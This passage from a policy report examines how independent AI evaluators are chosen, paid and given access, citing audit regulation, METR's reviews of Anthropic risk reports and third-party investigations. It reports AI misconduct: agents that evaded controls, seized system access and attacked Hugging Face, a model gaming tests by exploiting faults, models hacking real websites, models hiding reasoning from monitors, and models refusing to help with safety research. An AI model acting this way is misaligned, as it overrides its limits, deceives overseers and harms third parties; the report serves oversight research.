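Charnock and colleagues warn that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. They expect evaluators to have time for this at AL2 but not at AL1, although both levels have the same minimum of 20 business days. Actual access was often much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which is less than AL1's minimum. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's full access to a closed model's internal calculations.

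Some simple arithmetic shows why time and access matter. If a model behaves dangerously in a share s of attempts, the chance that an evaluator sees nothing wrong in n independent attempts is

P(miss) = (1 − s)ⁿ

A model that behaves dangerously once in every 100 attempts, on average, has an 82 per cent chance of showing no dangerous behaviour in 20 attempts, but a 5 per cent chance in 300. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers needs fewer attempts to estimate the rate of dangerous behaviour well.

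More information doesn't always make up for less access to the model. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is much easier to find by looking inside the model. An evaluator who can only send the model messages may miss the backdoor even with a complete copy of the training data.

### How confident can the evaluator be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

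| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for this release | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
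| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The developer carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several organisations |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The developer obeyed the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to evade detection |

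AAL-1 was the best available practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is ongoing, as AAL-3 requires, but it doesn't let METR examine everything, because Anthropic can withhold its models' architecture.

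The requirements for independence also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1 the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in the usual way. AAL-2 adds waiting periods between jobs and requires several sources of income. At AAL-3 someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. The auditors who need the deepest access must therefore have the fewest financial ties, so good methods don't replace ownership criteria in this scheme.

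### What a description of methods leaves out

People who rely on an evaluation need to know what the evaluator could have found. A regulator who reads that a model showed no sign of helping with cyberattacks should give that finding much more weight if the evaluator spent three months studying the model's internals than if it spent a week using an API. The regulator cannot learn how much time or access the evaluator had by looking at its shareholdings and donors.

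But in DeAngelo's formula, capacity mainly affects the chance of finding a fault. An evaluator's willingness to report the fault is much harder to judge from its methods. Arthur Andersen had skilled staff and access to Enron's books. A ban on selling Enron other services would have removed one reason to be lenient, but Andersen would still have wanted Enron to hire it again.

An evaluator can also be lenient without breaking its own rules. Suppose two evaluators promise to make a serious effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and in each one's tests the model almost completes an attack. One evaluator spends another week improving its instructions and tools, while the other reports that the model failed. Both have arguably kept their promise, and a reader comparing their descriptions of their methods would see no difference.

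### Inspecting the evaluators' work

One remedy is to have someone else inspect the evaluator's work. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do this for auditors of listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm can't influence the choice. They read the auditor's working papers and interview its staff.

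The most serious published findings concern audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. These made up 29 per cent of inspected audits in 2020, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The table shows the rates at the six largest firms, using figures from the PCAOB and from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

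| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These firms all have trained staff and written methods, and are legally barred from selling certain services to their audit clients, yet inspectors found that many of their opinions lacked enough support. The rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

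The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the inspectors had become more lenient. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and the post puts the odds that chance explains the fall at one in 14,000. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also privately ask the board to change a draft report.

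The post describes its suspicions as speculative. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors still found deficiencies in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025. This makes a general collapse in inspection standards less likely, but it doesn't rule out special treatment for the largest accounting firms. Outsiders can't easily tell better audits from softer inspections, because the PCAOB's own reports are one of the few measures of audit quality they have.

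The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would face the same problem. If politicians or developers could replace its board after an unwelcome report, its inspections would give little assurance about the evaluators, so it would also need governance protections.

AI evaluators would be easier to inspect than accountants in one respect. Software can record every message to and from a model, so an inspector could find test runs that the evaluator had left out of its report. Deciding whether the evaluator had tested enough would be harder without agreed criteria, but the inspector could still reject obvious failures, such as a claim of safety based on 20 attempts.

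### Tests with known answers

Medical laboratories face another kind of check, called proficiency testing. Most US laboratories that do more than simple tests must join a scheme whose organisers send them samples and already know the correct results. For most substances, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least 80 per cent right. It must handle them like patients' samples and may not send them to another laboratory.

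An AI scheme could give evaluators models with planted faults. Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had access to neither, failed. The experiment was small, but it supports the argument that an evaluator's access can determine what it finds.

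Such a scheme would need enough models to separate skill from luck. If evaluators had to find the fault in at least four of five models, an evaluator that normally finds half of such faults would pass about 19 per cent of the time, and one that normally finds 90 per cent would pass about 92 per cent. The scheme should also include sound models, so that an evaluator couldn't pass by declaring every model dangerous.

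Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a good score does not guarantee that an evaluator will find new kinds of fault. An evaluator that knows it is being tested also has no client to protect, so the result would show how well it finds faults but not whether it would report them candidly. To test both, a regulator could persuade a developer to include a faulty model in an ordinary evaluation without telling the evaluator. The evaluator would then have to report the fault while believing that its contract was at stake. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, these hidden tests could improve evaluators' behaviour in other evaluations too, because they would not know which one was the test.

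### An evaluator that also sells to the developer

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year testing a developer's models for hacking skills and $6 million selling training environments (sets of practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding) to the same developer. This combination is realistic, since Scale AI sells training data to developers and has also published rankings of their models.

The invented firm does badly on separation. If the model learned to cheat on the practice tasks, the firm's evaluators would have to report that their employer's product had taught it to do so. The sale could also distort the results even if the evaluators were unbiased. If their tests resembled the tasks the firm had sold, the model would already have practised for them, and might look better at hacking than it would be on unfamiliar networks, or more honest than it would be in unfamiliar situations.

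Selling environments to the developer also gives the firm more money to lose by being honest. If the firm keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, the developer is worth $250,000 a year to it as an evaluation client and $1.75 million once the environments are included. With a 40 per cent chance of losing all this business after a critical report, the expected cost of honesty rises from $100,000 to $700,000. If lying has an expected cost of $250,000, as in the earlier example, honesty is the more profitable choice only if the firm doesn't sell the environments.

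A firm that sold the developer a tool for blocking malicious requests couldn't credibly judge the developer's safeguards, because it would be evaluating its own product. It might still be able to credibly test something the tool didn't affect, such as the accuracy of the model's medical advice. Sarbanes-Oxley has similar exceptions for work that the audit won't cover, but the firm could still lose sales if its findings displeased the developer.

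Either firm could do very well on capacity, because its staff would know how the developer trains or protects its models and might find faults that an outsider would miss. The developer would have good reason to keep using such a firm for private advice, even if somebody else wrote the public report.

The firm could put its evaluators and salespeople in separate teams, as ISO/IEC 17020 requires of some inspection bodies that also design products. This would stop individuals from judging their own work, but the firm would still have the same profit at stake. It could instead follow the Sarbanes-Oxley approach and sell only to developers that it doesn't evaluate. A developer it did evaluate might object that the firm was earning most of its money from the developer's competitors.

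## Have independent evaluators produced better AI evaluations?

One evaluation can be better than another in at least four ways. It may cover more of the important risks or produce more accurate results. The evaluator may disagree with the developer when the evidence calls for it, or explain the work's limits clearly enough that readers know how far to trust it. These qualities don't always go together. An evaluator who agrees with everything in a developer's report may be accurate or timid, and readers can't tell which without checking the facts themselves.

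Comparing outsiders' evaluations with developers' own is difficult because the two groups differ in more than independence, especially in access and time. An outsider who finds a problem that the developer missed may have found it because they were more independent, were more skilled, or asked a different question. Developers also choose which evaluators to invite, and some can block publication of a report, so the published reports may be more favorable to developers than the full set would be.

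### What developers and outsiders report

The largest comparison concerns AI's effects on society rather than catastrophic risks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3:

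- 0 for no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. Even Google, which scored highest in a sample of 16 developers, averaged 1.30. The gap appeared in all seven subjects, though the estimate for working conditions is unreliable because few sources covered them.

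These scores measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was. The researchers' sampling method also favours third parties. They searched for papers on the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so they included a paper on bias because it covered bias. They included developers' release reports whatever the reports covered, and gave a report 0 for bias if it didn't mention it. The true difference in quality is therefore probably smaller than the difference in scores.

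Reuel and colleagues found the decline in developers' reporting even when they compared the same developers over time, which makes it harder to explain away. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. In 10 interviews with people from organisations that develop models, one interviewee said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies left out environmental impacts because they didn't want to look bad. Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to avoid either subject.

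Outsiders did well on bias, unequal performance and sensitive content, which anyone can test by using the product. They could do much less on energy use or working conditions because the developer holds that information. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports covered working conditions, and outsiders barely covered them. An evaluator's funding makes no difference if the developer won't disclose the information. Outsiders also concentrated on well-known models, mostly American, followed by Chinese, so many others received little scrutiny.

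The study excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because they covered other risks. The evidence on those evaluators comes from individual cases.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that could help cause a catastrophe later. METR spent about 10 weeks reviewing the report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a critique from an internal team, and private answers to its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning.

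Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so monitoring would reveal a bad motive. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model to act on a bad motive without writing it down. If so, the model's good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely because the model's abilities were so limited.

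The most valuable result of the review was that METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about how it had trained its own model. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its written reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

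An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference between the counts isn't the number that Anthropic fixed. But METR says that Anthropic dealt with many of its points, so the review improved Anthropic's report.

METR had less success verifying what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

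The next year METR was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because it couldn't yet fully automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this evidence:

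- The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49.
- Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, which could have made them feel pressure to lower their estimates.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly.
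- AI could speed up research dangerously before it automated the work completely.

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from months of use doesn't exist on the day a model is released. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

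In May, METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections METR expected. It recommended reading the original. Publishing both is useful because a developer's correction can otherwise remove the evidence that an outsider found anything wrong.

A separate review in March of the same model's sabotage risk had a similar result. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic overall but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

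METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. Anthropic may have been right, but it also agreed to the reviews voluntarily, and a developer is more likely to do that when it expects to pass. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its research-automation section, though it made no redactions. The reviews show that METR will publicly criticise a developer's evidence, but not what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release. Outside review can also depend on somebody asking for it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

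### How much control developers had over METR's publications

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then approved which private facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, for information only.

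The companies kept other forms of control. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without any public announcement, so readers would not know if one had left because it disliked METR's findings. Companies could also remove or anonymise private facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

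METR disclosed these terms in unusual detail, and admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. An evaluator can reasonably omit a claim it can't defend, but comparisons would have helped readers choosing between developers, and METR had more evidence for them than almost anyone else.

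A month later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms, with a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR (2026) says it understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

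METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, either by exploiting faults in the tests or by using methods the task didn't allow. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

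| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so a company could quote 270 hours to impress customers or 11 to reassure a regulator. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. This was less impressive than a single number, but more useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the test. METR still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

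### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated test would score them, rather than to steal its answers.

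Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their six days on site, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spoke in depth to nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. Most of these records were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so they relied on other AI agents, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis that was often hard to check. They caught some errors in this analysis late and expected that others remained. Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the output of the agents used for the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

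These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It was responsible for only about 5 per cent of the activity, according to the summary Greenblatt (2026) published under the same title. The arrangement is awkward, though none of this shows that the model distorted the findings. Investigators with more time could have relied less on the developer's model to examine the developer's incident. METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

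More time and data improved the work. At first the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for their third visit. They learned only then that a label they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent. The investigators and their funding hadn't changed between the visits, so this is fairly direct evidence that access affects accuracy.

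The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans for preventing another. OpenAI could also redact private information, although the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

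OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period and contains more evidence against the company's management. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that it could continue. In early July, they found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

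| | Outside investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Main subject | How the agents reasoned and worked together | How the agents got past its security, and what it plans to change |
| Period | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | May to July |
| Earlier warning signs | Mostly outside the agreed scope | Described, with an admission that some could have led to an earlier response |
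| Use of the other report | Did not see it before publication | Drew partly on the investigators' findings |

The outside report was no more critical than OpenAI's own. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was more candid, because it had excluded its own response from the outsiders' review. OpenAI also could not have kept the incident quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the breach first. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood did not check its account of the missed warnings.

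Wijk and colleagues said they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their main conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to investigate American air crashes and so doesn't depend on being invited.

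### When the evaluators' own tests went wrong

Outside evaluators also had serious failures that summer. In two cases, models under test reached real computer systems when they should have attacked only simulated ones. OpenAI (2026) described both on 4 August.

Irregular, a commercial evaluator, was running hacking exercises that were meant to be isolated from the internet. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but its own configuration error gave them access. In one exercise, an invented target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused its tests and made sure that affected third parties knew. It also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. OpenAI had supplied its model with reduced safeguards, as developers often do when an evaluator wants to measure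 a model's full abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the models internet access to make its tests more realistic. AISI says it compared seven models over 122 runs and identified 19 unsanctioned events, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* quotes the institute's description of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". AISI had told the models which systems were out of bounds, but not how they could use the internet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing safeguards.

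| Who ran the test | Type of body | Intended internet access | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer | None, except through controlled internal services | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach |
| Irregular | Commercial evaluator | None | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Open | The institute's monitoring detected it on 28 July; it told OpenAI on 3 August |

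The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, and no more than three days after the test began. OpenAI took 11 days, counting from 8 July, when its agents first got around their controls in the run-up to the attack. The incidents differed too much in scale for the comparison to prove that the institute is better at monitoring, but the institute did find the behaviour and tell the developer.

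These failures count against the claim that an outside evaluator is automatically safer or more competent. They also give developers a legitimate reason to set stricter terms. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Better isolation would protect the public, but a developer could use the same review to refuse a test it expected to be embarrassing. The institute reported on its own security changes in October, which is one way for an evaluator to show that it can run dangerous tests without the developer's supervision.

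### What the UK institute found

The UK institute has also produced results that differ from developers' own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while helping with code inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. A test that looked only for sabotage could have missed these refusals, which also slow safety research down.

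When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said in an accompanying document that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

On 28 September, AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust.

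Both results could be correct, because a model may behave better than its predecessor during ordinary coding and worse during a hacking exercise. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have expected Astra to respect its limits more reliably, without knowing that the improvement might not hold in some of the most dangerous situations. The institute gave a more accurate overall picture of Astra by testing something different, though it didn't show that OpenAI's figures were wrong.

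### What the cases reveal about ownership, governance and function

The evidence on ownership is the weakest. METR takes no money from developers and has criticised their evidence in public, but it has also softened or omitted material to preserve its relationships with them. Refusing payment didn't free it from pressure. It may have been under less pressure than a paid evaluator would have been, but none of these cases includes a paid evaluator doing the same work for comparison. The summer's accidents don't show whether ownership matters either, because they involved a developer, a private firm and a government institute.

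Governance had a clearer effect on what the public learned. OpenAI's choice of questions kept the earlier warning signs out of the outside report, so no one had to censor it. METR reported that no developer used its power over publication to change a conclusion in the reviews of Anthropic's reports or the GPT-5.6 Sol post. A rule that protected only publication would have left in place the larger restriction, which was OpenAI's control over the questions.

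The cases support judging access and skill separately when assessing an evaluator's function. The Hugging Face investigators got more accurate results when they had more data. The UK institute was able to design a revealing test of Astra, but its skill at measuring models had not prevented the failure in July.

No study has yet isolated the effect of ownership on AI evaluations. Such a study would need evaluators with different owners or funders to examine the same models with the same access and time, preferably with faults known to the researchers but hidden from the evaluators. The field may currently be too small for this. If unpaid evaluators reported 80 per cent of the faults they found and paid ones reported 60 per cent, researchers would need about 80 evaluations in each group, with one fault found in each, to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical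 standards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026.

In a cheaper experiment, researchers could give many reviewers the same test records and tell half of them that the developer was paying their fee. This would show whether payment changed how they interpreted the evidence. It couldn't reproduce the fear of losing access to the next model, which is the pressure METR describes in its own work.

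## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Lawmakers can't wait for such experiments before they decide how to pay evaluators. They have four main options. Developers can choose among licensed evaluators, a common fund can assign and pay them, insurers can hire them to protect their own money, or the government can test the models itself.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the result | What follows a bad report |
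|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed market | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, and anyone the law names | The developer fixes the fault or tries another evaluator |
| Pooled fund | The fund | All developers, through a compulsory fee | The developer and an oversight body in full; the public in summary | A response, a retest and possibly action by a regulator |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, and usually the developer | A higher premium, new conditions or no cover |
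| Government testing | A public agency | Taxpayers | The agency, often in secret | The agency decides |

### A market of licensed evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, calls her version of the licensed market "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed a similar system of "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes this model but summarises its supporters' argument that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition should push them to improve their standards and keep them current.

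But in this market the buyer is the developer. Some developers will want a rigorous evaluator, especially if their customers would distrust a weak one, while others will look for a lenient one. Keller Scholl made this objection in the newsletter Transformer in July 2026, using credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as his example. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, a bank that couldn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency went to another that would give it. Banks did this even though the agencies had government approval.

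Hadfield's version has a partial answer, because the government could punish a private regulator whose developers caused harm. This might work for common harms such as leaks of customer data, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, while a lenient one lets it rise to 1 per cent. After 10 years the lenient regulator would still have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, against 99 per cent for the strict one, so the government could hardly tell them apart by their results.

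Voluntary schemes also need to give developers a reason to take part. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that industry demand for independent assurance is still too weak and that venture capital investors are hesitant. An earlier version of California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected verified developers from some lawsuits, according to AI Frontiers. That protection, like the legal benefit in Connecticut's pilot, would have made lenient verifiers more attractive to developers.

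The developer may also control who sees the result, and could then keep an embarrassing one private. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, authorised Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers would be able to test their models once and then choose whether to share the results with governments' safety institutes.

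Some supporters of licences now want to limit developers' freedom to choose their evaluators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that Anthropic's policy framework combines licences with pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for evaluators.

### A common fund that assigns the work

Kalkar and colleagues have published a detailed plan for a pooled fund. It would work in six steps:

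1. A law obliges developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much testing their models are likely to need, with a sliding scale for different companies. Businesses that use other companies' AI would contribute later, as the scheme grows to cover them.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It belongs to the body that approves IVOs but has separate governance, in which developers and evaluators have no role. A public authority approves its budget and fees.
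3. Approved evaluators bid for each job with a test plan. The plan sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the access they need. The administrator rejects plans that are technically weak, insecure or understaffed, then compares the cost of the rest.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms oversees the assignment. If several evaluators qualify, it can rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications, but it can't choose a replacement.
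5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. The payment doesn't depend on what the evaluator found.
6. Part of the money goes into a reserve for repeat tests, incidents and retests after a fix. Neither the companies that pay nor the original evaluator can veto this work.

Assigning evaluators and repeating their tests both make the honesty condition easier to meet, and the Gujarat reform did both. Recording the plan before testing begins also prevents an evaluator from quietly dropping a test that embarrasses the developer. The evaluator can still investigate a surprising result, but it must report that work separately from the planned tests.

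Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures. Such a bonus would discourage leniency, but it would reward false alarms.

Comparing bids on cost could still favour less thorough test plans. If an evaluator offers 100 test runs for a third of the price of 300, and the fund administrator considers both plans adequate, the cheaper one has an advantage. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by having the approving body inspect some finished evaluations and letting the results influence later assignments. They would keep the findings from the administrator so that it can't punish an evaluator for bad news. But the approving body reads the full reports, and if its leaders disliked alarming findings, they could mark down the evaluators who honestly reported them, and those evaluators would then lose work.

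In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund auditors and mediate their assignment to audits. A single body would be simpler to set up than the collection of institutions that Kalkar and colleagues want. But unless its departments were well separated, an auditor that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose its accreditation, funding and next assignment together.

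In a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund that would select and pay assessors, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that this would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs about $1 million, so one $50 million contribution could pay for about 50 audits. The number of available auditors would probably be a tighter limit than the fund's money.

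Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it. They cited the Forum's AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the Forum has since taken over managing that fund, so the separation they proposed might not last either.

Proposals also differ on what industry money should fund. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that AI companies should pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their levy on reusable test methods. This comes close to paying for those definitions, because a test method often includes a judgement about what counts as passing. The objection is stronger against a voluntary fund, because a company that dislikes a standard can threaten to withhold its contribution.

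### Fees and reviews that already exist

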